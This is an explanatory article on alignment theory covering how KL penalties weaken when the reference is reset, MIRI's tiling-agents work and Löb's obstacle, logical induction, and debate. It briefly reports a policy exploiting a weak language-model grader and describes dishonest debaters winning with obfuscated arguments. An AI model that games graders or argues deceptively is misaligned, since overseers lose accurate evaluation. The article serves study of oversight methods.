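Developers often train in several rounds, and Lambert notes that the penalty's reference can be an earlier reinforcement learning checkpoint instead of the original model. The penalty then limits only the distance from the previous round's model. If the reward and λ stay the same, each round reweights outputs by exp(r/λ) again, so k rounds are equivalent to one round with a penalty k times weaker.

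Suppose the harmful action has a base probability of one in a million and a reward 5λ above the others, and each round uses the previous round's policy as its reference. The KL-penalized optimum takes the action about 0.015% of the time after one round, 2% after the second, 77% after the third and 99.8% after the fourth, although no single round's policy diverges very far from its own reference. Resetting the reference weakens quantilizers too, since four rounds with q = 10% can make an action 10,000 times as likely, but the harmful action would reach at most 1%.

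### Reasoning models and the disappearing penalty

Lambert's textbook describes the KL penalty as the most popular way to limit RLHF as of 2026. Many developers no longer use it in training with automatically checked rewards. *Lecture 10* reports that developers often dropped the penalty when training reasoning models to speed up learning, even before those models used tools.

In recent work, GLM-5's developers removed the KL penalty "to accelerate RL improvement", and the published recipes for Kimi K2 through K3 use neither a KL penalty nor a reference policy. Lambert's group measured the trade-off while training TMax, a model that works in a computer terminal. A small penalty made training collapses less severe but lowered the reward, so the final recipe left it out. Developers that publish less may do something different.

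Newer recipes instead limit how far the policy moves from the version that generated the current batch of training data. This helps with long tasks, where training can become unstable if the two versions differ too much. In TMax, the instabilities grew once conversations exceeded ten model turns and were absent below five. For safety purposes, though, this method is like resetting the reference after every round, because it doesn't limit the total distance from the base policy.

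Even without a penalty, models may stay fairly close to the original policy. Lambert cites work by Idan Shenfeld and colleagues, who found that reinforcement learning tends to settle on nearby solutions because the model learns from its own outputs. This is an observed tendency and doesn't come with a bound like Taylor's.

Lambert's argument for dropping the penalty is that checkable rewards are much less prone to overoptimization than reward models. This is most convincing for exact checks, such as whether a sum is correct, and less so for rubrics graded by a language model, because a policy can learn to exploit a weak grader, as it did in experiments by Mahmoud and colleagues.

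## Why did the tiling agents programme decline?

A KL penalty or a quantilizer limits a system only as long as nobody removes it. A system that can rewrite its own code, or design its replacement, might remove it. Researchers working on tiling agents studied when such a system can approve a successor at least as capable as itself and still be sure that the successor will pursue the same goals. The name compares generations of agents to floor tiles, each repeating the pattern of the one before. MIRI made this question an early priority of its technical research. In late 2024 Abram Demski wrote that he was the only person he knew of who had worked on tiling and still did.

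### Löb's theorem and the obstacle

The first tiling agents were imaginary agents that act only on proof. Such an agent has a set of axioms and rules, T, strong enough for arithmetic, and takes an action only after proving in T that the action is safe. Write T ⊢ P for "T proves P". Because proofs can be coded as numbers, T can also express the claim that it proves P, written □P. In 1955 Martin Löb proved a theorem that *Diminishing Returns in Expanding Generative Models and Godel-Tarski-Lob Limits* (2026) states in essentially this form:

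if T ⊢ (□P → P), then T ⊢ P

In words, T can prove "if P is provable, then P is true" only when it can already prove P.

That is surprising, because the implication looks harmless for any P. When P is "0 = 1", the implication means that T never proves 0 = 1, i.e. that T is consistent. If T could prove this, then by Löb's theorem it would also prove 0 = 1. So a consistent T cannot prove its own consistency, which is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

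The proof uses a sentence ψ built to be equivalent to "if ψ is provable, then P". Assume that T proves □P → P, and reason inside T. Suppose ψ is provable. Then "if ψ is provable, then P" is provable too. It is also provable that ψ is provable, because checking a proof is mechanical. So P is provable, and by the assumption P is true. Therefore, if ψ is provable, then P. This statement is equivalent to ψ, so T proves ψ. T then also proves that ψ is provable, and P follows.

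Now suppose an agent wants to replace itself with a copy that sorts lists faster but follows the same rule and uses the same T. It might argue as follows:

1. The successor takes an action only if T proves that the action is safe.
2. So if the successor takes action b, T proves that b is safe.
3. So b is safe.

The third step needs □(b is safe) → (b is safe), for every b the successor might choose. By Löb's theorem, the agent can prove this only for actions it can already prove safe. It would therefore have to check all the successor's future actions in advance, which defeats the purpose of building a successor that can handle new situations. This problem, called the Löbian obstacle, arises even if the agent changes nothing and only checks whether its own future actions will be safe. If the missing principle were added to T as an axiom, T would prove every action safe, including the harmful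 ones, again by Löb's theorem.

The simple fix is to give the successor a weaker system. Let T₁ be T₀ plus the axiom that whatever T₀ proves is true. An agent using T₁ can then approve a successor that uses T₀, but that successor cannot approve another agent using T₀. An agent that starts with ten such layers can have ten generations of descendants, each weaker than its parent, and the last cannot approve a successor. *Escaping the Löbian Obstacle*, a LessWrong post by a newcomer to AI safety, points out that this also looks like a major problem for people who want to trust an AI system that reasons better than they do.

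### The 2013 paper and what its solutions gave up

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, released a draft paper on the obstacle with Marcello Herreshoff in June 2013. His announcement, *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, explains why he thought proof might matter. If an AI system rewrites itself a million times, and each rewrite has an independent one-in-a-million chance of corrupting its goals, the chance of at least one corruption is about 63%. Statistical testing leaves a small risk at every step. A proof adds no such risk if its axioms are true, and a computer chip is predictable enough for proofs about code to be useful.

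Yudkowsky conceded that the paper was "very far off from how a realistic AI would work". He compared it to describing a perfect chess player with unlimited computing power. He argued that such a description is a long way from building the chess computer Deep Blue, but that someone who couldn't give one would be confused about chess.

The paper gives two ways around the obstacle. The mathematician Nik Weaver responded in December 2013 with *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness*, which describes both constructions as infinite sequences of agents. Each agent can prove that it is justified in activating the next, and no agent's deductive power falls below a level fixed at the start. In one construction, each agent reasons in a slightly different theory from its parent.

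The other, parametric polymorphism, lets every generation use the same axioms. It adds to T a symbol κ that stands for an unspecified whole number. A new axiom states that if T proves a statement about κ, and κ is above zero, then the statement holds with κ − 1 in place of κ. Each generation's trust in the next therefore lowers κ by one, so if κ is 3, the guarantee runs out after three generations. No agent knows the value of κ. Someone outside the system can see that the argument works for every value, but the agent cannot conclude this, because doing so would amount to the general self-trust that Löb's theorem rules out.

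An agent can also trust its successors too much. In another 2013 note, Yudkowsky imagined an agent that must press a button at some point. Each day it proves that its successor will make sure the button gets pressed, so it doesn't press the button itself. Every successor reasons the same way, and none of them ever presses it. A satisfactory theory has to allow enough trust for an agent to build a successor, but not so much that it can put off its work forever.

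Weaver also suggested using the second agent only as a theorem-proving assistant that does not act. The first agent already knows how to justify accepting the assistant's conclusions one at a time, so it does not need to approve all its judgments in advance. But this gives up the independent successor that the research was about.

The larger open problem was how to handle probability. Proofs are monotonic, so learning a new fact never invalidates an old proof, but it can lower an agent's confidence in a plan from 99% to 60%. The 2013 paper has only what its abstract calls "a very crude extension" to uncertain environments, and it leaves open how a self-modifying agent that maximizes expected utility should decide.

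### Vingean reflection

Later work used the name Vingean reflection, after the novelist Vernor Vinge, who found that he could not write convincingly about characters much more intelligent than people. An agent likewise cannot predict exactly what a smarter successor will do, so Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's Vingean principle requires the agent to base its trust on general facts about how the successor reasons. The *MIRI Technical Research Agenda* (2014) had a section on the subject, and Nate Soares and Benja Fallenstein published a paper on it in January 2015.

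MIRI researchers also looked for agents that could reason about themselves using probabilities. By 2013, Christiano, Yudkowsky and others had found a way for a system to assign probabilities to statements about its own probabilities without contradiction, but nobody could compute it in practice. Jessica Taylor, Fallenstein and Christiano then developed reflective oracles, which let an agent include itself in its model of the world. But the oracles assume a computer that can look up the output of any computation, including its own. An agent with such a computer could foresee its successor's every action, so it wouldn't need Vingean reflection.

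### The dispute on LessWrong

Critics on LessWrong attacked the programme's relevance more than its mathematics. Under the 2013 announcement, one asked why the paper's model was more likely to matter than one that treated a self-improving AI as the Chinese economy, or as a chess program that adjusts its own evaluation of positions. The commenter argued that if there were something like 10¹⁰ equally plausible models, work on any one of them would almost certainly be wasted, and that it would be better to wait until the form of advanced AI became clearer.

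Yudkowsky replied that a first formalization is useful because people can then say exactly what it fails to do. Before the paper, for instance, nobody could have said that its method fails for expected-utility agents because probabilistic reasoning isn't monotonic.

Jacob Steinhardt, then a graduate student with experience in AI and program verification, made a more technical objection later that year. He argued that people predict their own behaviour well enough without solving the Löbian obstacle, and that researchers in program analysis prove facts about software every day, although no algorithm can decide such questions for every program. Fallenstein replied that the obstacle has little to do with undecidability, because the research starts with an agent that accepts only provably safe rewrites. The obstacle is that this agent cannot use its policy as a reason to trust a successor that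 follows the same policy.

Steinhardt then sketched an alternative in which an AI system limits itself to rewrites that are easy to check, for example by dividing the states of the world into finitely many groups and listing every possible move between them. A computer can then determine whether a rewrite is safe, because the question is about a finite machine. Fallenstein accepted that this kind of reasoning can verify a particular program. But the first agent in a long chain also has to vouch for the millionth, which the 999,999th will design using principles the first cannot understand. The first agent can only argue in general terms that safe agents build safe agents, and Löb's theorem blocks that argument.

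Steinhardt's last objection was that MIRI had no concrete example of the problem occurring, while the examples from his own work suggested otherwise. Fallenstein had toy models, but admitted that he couldn't describe a realistic self-rewriting AI that ran into the obstacle, because he couldn't describe any realistic self-rewriting AI. Christiano, who had helped with the mathematics, defended the work on narrower grounds. No formal theory captured the reasoning "my decisions are good because my beliefs correspond to reality", and he found this gap interesting even if nobody ever built an AI that acted on proofs.

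Although Fallenstein was right about the logic, Steinhardt was closer to right about AI, because neural networks choose their actions through trained weights rather than by searching for proofs. The obstacle in its original form therefore doesn't arise for them. The general worry still applies, because developers cannot check in advance everything a more capable successor will do.

### When the work stopped, and why

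Forum links suggest that most activity on tiling agents had ended by about 2015. Of the thirteen later posts and comments listed as linking to Yudkowsky's 2013 announcement, ten are from 2013 and 2014, and the others are from 2017, 2020 and 2023. LessWrong's *tiling agents* page lists the 2015 post on Vingean reflection among its references. By 2019, *Embedded Agency* treated tiling as one of several problems of delegating to a successor, alongside the problem of how a successor can respect the goals of a creator it can see is inconsistent.

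The programme declined partly because the problem was hard. The 2013 paper left open how a self-modifying agent should decide under uncertainty, and for more than a decade no one published the kind of answer MIRI wanted. But few people were working on it. Demski thought in 2024 that focused work could improve the results significantly, and new theorems appeared within months of his call for collaborators, so neglect probably explains some of the delay.

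The mismatch with learned systems better explains why no outsiders took over. A MIRI staff member wrote in 2013 that strongly self-modifying systems were at least 15 years away, and that the institute didn't expect experts in existing fields to be very interested. Demski later lost interest in the Löbian approach. He now thinks it is better to prove a safety property of a whole system, under reasonable assumptions, than to have the system prove each action safe. He also attributes the shortage of researchers partly to timelines, since many people in the field expect advanced AI soon and tiling results are still far from giving practical advice.

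Secrecy didn't start the decline, because posts on tiling had nearly stopped by November 2018, when MIRI announced that it would keep most new results private by default. Unpublished work may still have made it harder for others to join in. Demski mentions many unpublished results, including a limited tiling theorem by Sam Eisenstat for agents based on logical inductors, which have a form of trust in their own future beliefs.

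So few people worked on tiling that losing three or four could have ended the programme, but the dates of their departures don't show whether they left a promising project or left because progress had stalled. MIRI's decision to put policy and public communication ahead of technical research came too late to explain a decline that began around 2015, though it helps explain why Demski was looking for his own funding in 2024.

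Papers from 2026 still mention the obstacle, mostly without depending on it. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) cites tiling and Vingean reflection as earlier work on agents that reason about their successors, but bases its own proofs on Kleene's recursion theorem. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) names the obstacle as one of two formal limits on recursive self-improvement, then avoids it by requiring only approximate trust in a successor over a fixed number of steps.

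Löb's theorem, which stops an agent from trusting its successor, has found a more active use in the theory of programs that can read each other's source code. A program called DupocBot(k) cooperates only if it finds a proof of at most k symbols that its opponent will cooperate with it. Suppose two copies meet. If there is a short enough proof that both cooperate, both will find it and cooperate, so the claim that they cooperate is true whenever it has such a proof. A version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length then implies that the proof exists, so the two copies cooperate.

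*Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) proves this result with a weaker assumption than earlier versions about how long it takes a system to check its own proofs. *Math for AI safety* (2026) raises the question of how long the proofs must be, since a bound with explicit constants would show how much computation the argument needs. Both use the mathematics outside the programme, but neither answers the question about successors.

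### Trust without proofs

Demski restarted work on that question in late 2024, when he recruited volunteers through AI Safety Camp, a part-time research programme. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) defines trust without mentioning proofs. One agent trusts another if it would not prefer to modify the other when given the chance. Trust therefore depends on which modifications are available. A set of properties tiles if an agent with those properties trusts its later self.

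The same definition of trust applies between people and AI systems. People can justifiably trust an AI system if they have good reason not to want to change its decisions, and one way to state the alignment problem is as the problem of building such a system. An AI system that trusts people does not want to interfere when they shut it down or alter it.

The approach relies on Stuart Armstrong's 2013 point that Löb's theorem doesn't hold for probabilistic reasoning. Demski and colleagues study updateless decision theory (UDT), which chooses the action the agent would have wanted to commit to before it learned anything. In one of their examples, a perfect predictor flips a fair coin. If it lands heads, the predictor asks the agent for $10. If it lands tails, the predictor pays the agent $100, but only if the agent would have paid on heads. Before the flip, an agent that would pay expects to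 gain 0.5 × $100 − 0.5 × $10 = $45. An agent that updates its beliefs will refuse once it sees heads, so before the flip it has a reason to rewrite itself into one that pays. Its decision rule therefore doesn't tile. A UDT agent pays without needing to rewrite itself.

The paper's main text has three theorems, each showing that a UDT agent has no strict preference for modifying itself. An appendix proves a variant of the third from slightly different assumptions. Theorem 1 covers agents that choose their whole policy at once, and is almost trivial because such an agent has no later decision to trust. Theorem 2 covers agents that choose one action at a time, which can fail to coordinate with themselves. Suppose an agent chooses between a red and a green button twice, without remembering its first choice, and earns $10 for two greens, $5 for two reds and nothing otherwise. If it thinks there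 is an 80% chance that it picks red the other time, red has an expected value of $4 and green $2, so it settles for red. Theorem 2 assumes that such failures never occur, which the paper calls "a bold and unjustifiable assumption".

Theorem 3 comes closer to the original goal, because the agent knows its own decision rule but not which actions the rule will produce. A rewrite that forces a particular later action is worth the same as acting normally now and happening to take that action later, so it cannot be worth more than the best combination of a present and a later action. If the agent expects its later self to choose the later action in that combination, the rewrite gains nothing.

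The theorem needs strong assumptions. A rewrite can change only one choice and cannot trigger further rewrites. The agent must also know how good its later choice will be without knowing what the choice is. The paper compares this to knowing the value of your next chess move before you have found it. Demski and colleagues admit that this second assumption nearly violates the Vingean principle. They call their proofs "mathematical sketches" and expect a realistic version to need a theory of agents with limited computing power.

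Two attempts to weaken these assumptions followed. One lets different instances of a UDT agent communicate, an idea that Demski credits to Scott Garrabrant in working notes posted as abramdemski (2025). Demski's first proof sketch was wrong, and he discarded several drafts while testing how much Anthropic's Claude 4 could help. The other is *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, an unsigned online manuscript available by June 2026. It shows that an agent that misjudges the value of its later choice by at most ε prefers a rewrite by at most ε. It also argues that a learning agent's average preference for rewriting shrinks to zero over time.

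The manuscript shows no sign of peer review. Its guarantee is also weaker than it sounds, because an average can shrink to zero even if the agent strongly prefers a rewrite on rare occasions, and a single permanent rewrite could be enough to remove a safety property. One version of the result also requires the agent to try every combination of ordinary actions infinitely often, which would be dangerous if any of them did irreversible harm.

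James Payor returned to agents that act on proofs in *Working through a small tiling result* (2025). The program it describes accepts provably safe successors but fails to prove itself safe, and a small change restores its self-trust. Demski now works at AFFINE and supervises fellows through the MATS training programme. His MATS page, *Abram Demski*, describes self-trust as the simpler case, to be solved before asking when people can trust AI. If the work goes well, he expects it to give AI engineers useful advice, and he is already guessing at that advice so that others can test it on current models.

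## Why has logical induction had so little use in alignment?

An agent that acts only on proof cannot treat a mathematical claim as probably true. MIRI's researchers wanted a theory of such partial belief, partly because an agent that cannot work out in advance what its successor will compute still needs sensible expectations about it. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen et al., 2016) provided one. Its algorithm assigns a probability to every statement in a formal language and improves the probabilities as it runs longer. It met most of the researchers' requirements, but it has had few known uses since then, mostly within the same research community.

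### How probability theory assumes the problem away

Someone can be unsure what a computer will print for two reasons. They may not know its input, which might depend on a coin toss they didn't see. Or they may know the program and the input but not have worked out the answer, for instance when the program prints whether the 87,653rd digit of π is odd or even. This second kind of doubt is called logical uncertainty, and more thinking can resolve it without observing anything new.

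Standard probability theory can't represent uncertainty about mathematical facts. One of its laws is that if A implies B, then B is at least as probable as A. Let B be the claim that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. If B is true, every statement implies it, including 1 + 1 = 2, which has probability 1, so B must have probability 1 too. If B is false, the same argument applied to its negation gives B a probability of 0. A reasoner who obeys the laws exactly is therefore certain of every digit of π. This problem has been known since at least 1950, when the statistician I. J. Good wrote about it.

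The standard defence of the laws of probability is the Dutch book argument. Someone whose probabilities break these laws will accept a set of bets that loses money whatever happens. But a bookmaker may be able to build such a set against someone unsure about a digit of π just by calculating that digit. Garrabrant and his co-authors weakened the requirement to avoid such bets so that it covers only those an efficient program could find.

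### Prices that no efficient trader can beat

*Logical Induction* treats probabilities as prices in a market. On day n, every sentence φ has a price between 0 and 1, and a share of φ is worth $1 if φ is true and nothing if it is false. A deductive process publishes a growing list of theorems, for example everything the standard axioms of arithmetic can prove in at most n characters. A trader is a program that places orders each day at the current prices, and it is efficient if its running time is at most polynomial in n.

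Suppose the market's price is $0.40 for φ and $0.50 for its negation, ¬φ, every day. Each day, a trader buys one share of each for $0.90. Exactly one of the two sentences is true, so the pair is worth $1 and the trader gains $0.10 whichever it is. After 1,000 days it has gained $100 without risk. If the prices were $0.70 and $0.60, the trader would instead sell one share of each, collecting $1.30 and owing $1.

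To value a trader's shares before any proof arrives, the definition uses worlds. A world marks every sentence true or false in a way that respects words such as "and" and "not", and it stays open as long as it agrees with the theorems published so far. If Tᵢ is the trader's order on day i, including the cash it pays or receives, the trader exploits the market when the set of values

{ W(T₁ + … + Tₙ) : n ≥ 1, W open on day n }

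has a lower limit but no upper limit. A logical inductor is a market that no efficient trader exploits. It may price φ and ¬φ badly for a million days, which would cost it $100,000 against the trader above, but it cannot do so forever.

A trader can also profit from sentences that are never proved or disproved. In an example from the paper, the axioms prove "φ or ψ" but neither φ nor ψ. A trader buys ten shares of φ at $0.20 and ten of ψ at $0.30, for a total of $5. Once "φ or ψ" is proved, the shares are worth at least $10 in every world consistent with the theorems proved so far.

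The one technical restriction is that a trader's orders must vary continuously with prices. Consider the sentence "the price of this sentence today is below $0.50". If the price is below $0.50, the sentence is true and a share is worth $1. At $0.50 or above, it is false and a share is worth nothing. Without this restriction, a trader could buy below $0.50, sell otherwise, and profit at any price. A continuous trader that buys at low prices and sells at high ones must do neither at some price in between.

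### How to build such a market

Garrabrant and colleagues proved that a computable market of this kind exists for any deductive process. Their algorithm works as follows:

1. It lists every efficient trader by going through all pairs of a program and a polynomial. On day n, each program runs only for as many steps as its polynomial allows, and if it has not produced a valid order by then, it doesn't trade.
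2. It gives the traders budgets. Nobody can tell in advance how much a trader might lose, so the algorithm runs copies of each one with budgets of $1, $2, $3 and so on. It shrinks any order that could push a copy's losses past its budget in an open world.
3. It merges the copies into one trading firm. The copy of trader k with budget b has the weight 2^(−k−b), so the firm can lose at most Σ b·2^(−k−b) = $2 in total. If any trader could win without limit, the firm could too, because a fixed fraction of an unlimited gain is still unlimited.
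4. It sets the day's prices so that the firm gains at most 2^(−n) dollars in any world.

The firm therefore gains less than $1/2 + $1/4 + $1/8 + … = $1 over all days. The firm doesn't exploit the market, so no efficient trader does.

The last step uses Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, which states that a continuous map from a cube to itself leaves at least one point where it was. The map takes a list of prices, adds to each price the number of shares the firm would buy at those prices, and limits the result to between 0 and 1. At a fixed point, the firm leaves a sentence alone, buys it at $1 or sells it at $0, and none of these can make money.

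Suppose the firm consisted of one trader that buys 1 − p − q shares each of φ and ¬φ, where p and q are their prices. The map turns prices of 0.40 and 0.50 into 0.50 and 0.60, and then back again, so applying it repeatedly from there never reaches a fixed point, even though every pair of prices that adds up to 1 is one. The algorithm instead finds an approximate fixed point by trying lists of prices until one works.

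The idea of choosing forecasts to defeat a known bettor is older than logical induction. In 2005 Vladimir Vovk, Akimichi Takemura and Glenn Shafer called it defensive forecasting, and showed that for any continuous betting strategy a forecaster can choose probabilities that stop the strategy from making money. *Logical Induction* (2016) compares its method to a 2012 algorithm by Beygelzimer, Langford and Pennock, which learns by running a prediction market. It extends this approach to every sentence of a formal language, including sentences about the market's own prices.

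### What the criterion guarantees

Most of the paper's theorems are proved the same way, by assuming that the prices lack some good property and then describing an efficient trader that would exploit its absence.

If the price of φ kept falling below $0.40 and rising above $0.60, a trader could buy low, sell high and gain at least $0.20 each time. It would have to hold at most one share at a time, because buying more in every round would put no limit on its possible losses. Logical induction rules out traders with limited losses and unlimited gains, so every price converges. The limiting prices obey the laws of probability, with theorems at 1, sentences the axioms refute at 0, and sentences they can't settle in between.

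Convergence alone is easy to achieve, since a program could give every sentence 0 until a proof turns up and then switch to 1. Logical induction has a stronger property. If a program can quickly write down a sequence of theorems, the price of the nth theorem on day n tends to $1, however long the proofs are. For example, suppose a very slow program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, but the axioms can prove this only one input at a time, by running the program. Running it on input n may take far more than n days, yet for large n the market prices the claim about that input close to $1 by day n. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to G. H. Hardy, who came to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan's conjectures after verifying enough of them. When no efficient program can find a pattern, the price tends to the overall frequency, so the claim that some remote digit of π is a 7 is priced at about 10 cents.

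**Calibration.** Among the sentences priced near 80%, the share that turn out to be true approaches 80% if it converges, but it may not. Suppose sentences come in blocks of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, and a different unpredictable digit of π decides whether each block is all true or all false. The right price for each sentence is 50%, but just after a true block of a billion, at least 90% of all the sentences so far priced at 50% have been true. The theorem then guarantees only that the running share keeps coming back towards 50%. The paper proves that the average error shrinks to zero when an efficient program can work out earlier answers before the market has to price the next sentence.

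**Self-trust.** Roughly,

P_now(φ, given that P_later(φ) > p) ≥ p

Conditional on the market pricing φ above 95% next year, its price for φ today is at least about 95%. This is close to the kind of trust that the Löbian obstacle rules out for agents that act on proof. Self-reference doesn't break the market either. If a sentence is true exactly when its own price on day n is below 80%, that price tends to 80% as n grows, and it gets so close that no efficient trader can predict whether it will be above or below.

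The self-trust theorem is the most obviously relevant to alignment, and Sam Eisenstat's limited tiling result builds on agents that use logical induction. But the theorem is about a market's trust in its own later prices. A developer would also want to know whether an agent can trust a successor with a different design, and what that successor will do.

"Logical Induction" collects seventeen properties that earlier writers had wanted from reasoning about mathematics. Its criterion builds in two of them, that the method is computable and that it is hard to exploit, and ten more follow. The algorithm doesn't run efficiently, and it cannot concentrate its computation on the claims that matter for a decision. Another of the properties, becoming certain of a general law after checking every instance, is impossible for any computable method whose limiting beliefs are consistent.

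### Guarantees without a deadline

"Logical Induction" calls its algorithm "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". It gives no specific running time, because that depends on the order in which the algorithm lists traders and prices. If the traders' combined trade covers 100 sentences, the most direct way to test one list of prices is to value that trade under 2¹⁰⁰ combinations of true and false, or about 10³⁰. Even with prices in whole cents, there are more than 10²⁰⁰ possible lists.

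The proof limits how much any one trader can win. The firm gains less than $1 overall, and losses by its other traders can offset at most $2 of one trader's winnings, so the copy of trader k with budget b can never be ahead by more than 3 × 2^(k+b) dollars. For the 100th trader on the list, with a budget of $1, that is about 7.6 × 10³⁰ dollars. If this trader gains $0.10 a day from φ and ¬φ, the limit allows the mispricing to last nearly 10³² days, while the universe is about 5 × 10¹² days old. The market may correct itself much sooner, but the proof doesn't show that it will.

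A better algorithm could improve on those numbers, but no program can calculate general deadlines for a logical inductor's prices to approach $1 on theorems. Suppose a program took any sentence φ and any margin ε, and gave a day after which the price of φ stays above 1 − ε if φ is a theorem. We could then decide whether any φ is a theorem by searching for a proof while also checking, for smaller and smaller ε, whether the price is ever too low after the deadline. If φ is a theorem, we eventually find a proof. If it isn't, its price settles below $1, so we eventually find a price that is too low. But no program can decide whether any given sentence is provable from axioms strong enough to describe computer programs.

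The theorems also guarantee nothing about any finite period. The paper proves that a logical inductor remains one after someone changes its prices on finitely many days. No record of a system's past guesses, however long or bad, can therefore show that the system isn't a logical inductor, so the criterion fails the test of checked predictions. Developers who want good guesses about unproven statements can instead train a neural network and measure its errors on questions it hasn't seen.

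### The 2016 forecast and what came of it

Andrew Critch, who co-wrote *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Critch and colleagues), had higher hopes. His slides for a talk on the result present it as a way to reason about very capable AI systems before they exist. Researchers can assume that such a system will roughly follow rational choice theory in choosing actions and probability theory in updating its beliefs, but they had no comparable theory of how it would reason with limited computing time.

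Critch listed using logical inductors "to pose and solve new problems in AI alignment" as one path forward. Slides for a seminar version of the talk, *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues), mention only asking new questions. Critch had not expected such a solution for at least a decade, and he took its arrival as a sign that other problems that seemed out of reach, such as decision theory and logical counterfactuals, might also be solvable. He also hoped to see game theory and economics reworked for agents with limited computing power.

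A table in both sets of slides shows one reason for caution. Rational choice theory has a few axioms, and any agent that satisfies them behaves as if it maximizes expected utility. This lets researchers argue that advanced AI systems will resemble utility maximizers. The table's row for logical uncertainty has question marks in place of axioms. Without axioms, the case that an advanced system would resemble a logical inductor rests on the weaker point that such a system should be hard to exploit.

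*A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) is the original team's short restatement of the criterion and its main consequences, so it isn't evidence of outside use. The later programme on heuristic arguments also estimates mathematical quantities whose values nobody has proved, but with different tools.

#### Counterfactuals

Some of the authors tried to apply the theory to counterfactuals. If a program always chooses X, it is mathematically impossible for it to choose Y. A logical inductor gives no ready answer about what would happen if the program chose Y, because the price of "the program chooses Y" tends to 0, and probabilities conditional on an event of probability 0 are undefined.

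Benson-Tilsen's *Training Garrabrant inductors to predict counterfactuals* proposes a modified market in which traders receive a possible action as an extra input. The market produces separate prices for each action, which the agent uses to compare expected utilities. The algorithm later judges traders on their predictions for the action the agent took.

An agent that chooses actions using a logical inductor's prices needs the 2016 construction itself, including its traders and budgets. But Benson-Tilsen warned that this scheme "probably suffers from spurious counterfactuals", which are false beliefs about an action that survive because the agent never takes it. Suppose action X earns $5 and action Y earns $10, but the prices imply that Y earns nothing. The agent chooses X every time, so the traders responsible for the mistake never lose money on it.

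#### Bounded inductive rationality

*A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Caspar Oesterheld, Abram Demski and Vincent Conitzer, 2023) deals with this by requiring the agent to test hypotheses. A hypothesis in this theory is an efficient program that recommends an option and promises a reward. If a hypothesis keeps promising more than the agent expects to earn, the agent has to keep testing its recommendations until the results show that they don't earn the promised reward. In the example, the agent tests the hypothesis that promises $10 for Y, receives $10, and learns to choose Y.

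The theory comes closest to what Critch forecast, because it covers decisions as well as beliefs and includes a theorem about which strategies its agents can settle on when they play against each other. Like logical induction, it is built as a kind of market, in which hypotheses bid for control of each decision and drop out when they run out of money. The idea of competing against every efficient rival comes from logical induction, but the theory has its own criterion, and its proofs don't depend on the 2016 theorem. Demski had worked at MIRI, so this is only partly a case of outside use.

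#### Checking forecasts for arbitrage

The use closest to current AI practice needs even less of the theory. Nobody can score a forecast until the event has happened, so Daniel Paleka and colleagues, in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024), checked whether forecasts were consistent with each other. They asked language models logically related questions and measured how much a trader could be sure of winning by betting at the models' probabilities. If a model gives both the Democratic and the Republican candidate a 60% chance of winning the same election, a trader can sell a $1 bet on each for a total of $1.20 and will owe at most $1. The models' scores on these checks correlated with how accurate their forecasts turned out to be.

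This is the trader from the φ and ¬φ example, applied to a short list of questions. It doesn't need a list of all efficient traders, a deductive process or a fixed point, and the Dutch book arguments of the 1930s would have been enough to justify it. The checks are weaker than the 2016 criterion. A forecaster that gives every statement and its negation 50% passes the check on negations, although its answers contain no information. A logical inductor could not price theorems that way indefinitely, because traders would buy them at $0.50 and collect $1 once they were proved.

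## How well has the complexity theory of debate held up?

A consistency check can catch a forecaster whose answers contradict each other, but not one whose answers are consistent and wrong. *AI Safety via Debate* (2018), by Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, proposed a way to catch such mistakes too. Two AI systems argue about an answer in front of a human judge, and training rewards whichever one the judge believes. The accompanying theory concerns how hard a question the judge can settle correctly.

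In the 2018 model, the judge is a program that runs in polynomial time, meaning its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length. The two debaters have unlimited computing power. If both play as well as possible, the judge reaches the right answer to any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. Most complexity theorists believe this class includes far more problems than the judge could solve alone.

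A halving game shows how a slow judge can settle a dispute about a very long computation. Suppose Alice claims that a program will print "yes" after 2¹⁰⁰ steps. She writes down what the program's memory will contain at the halfway point. Her opponent, Bob, picks the half he thinks is wrong, and she writes down the memory at the midpoint of that half. After 100 rounds they disagree about a single step, which the judge can check. If Alice is right, she can defend whichever half Bob picks. If she is wrong, at least one half is wrong in every round, and Bob wins by always picking a wrong one.

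To do that, Bob has to know which half is wrong. Checking the first half directly would take 2⁹⁹ steps, or about 20 billion years at a trillion steps per second. Assuming unlimited computing power removes this difficulty. The idea of such a contest is older than AI safety. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) traces it to a 1981 paper by Ashok Chandra and co-authors.

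### Arguments with a flaw nobody can find

*Debate update*, a 2020 forum post by Barnes and Christiano, describes tests of debate with people as both judges and debaters, mostly on physics questions. Dishonest debaters found several tricks, and the team changed the rules to stop them. For example, a debater could make an ambiguous statement and later choose whichever meaning suited them. To prevent this, the team added cross-examination, which lets the opponent question a saved copy of the debater that doesn't know which part of the argument the debate has moved on to. Cross-examination also extended the theorem from PSPACE to NEXP, a class that includes problems whose proofs may be exponentially long, though again only for debaters with unlimited computing power.

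The team found no remedy for what they called obfuscated arguments. In such an argument, both debaters know that the conclusion is false and that at least one step must be wrong, but neither can tell which. Barnes and Christiano illustrate this with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number. A fast test shows that it isn't prime, but nobody has published its factors. A dishonest debater who wants to argue that it is prime can pick a number X and claim that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X and none above X. At least one of these claims must be false, but the honest debater would have to factor the number to know which.

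Barnes and Christiano don't think this example would defeat debate in practice, because the honest debater could explain to the judge that proving the test correct is much easier than factoring. They couldn't find such a difference in the physics debates. The dishonest debater would choose a subclaim that sounded reasonable and had about an even chance of being true if the main answer was wrong, then repeat the process until the argument rested on many such subclaims. Honest arguments were also long and fragile. In two that they mapped, less than half the structure contained about 30 claims, and the judge often had to be at least 99% confident about a single claim to favour the honest side.

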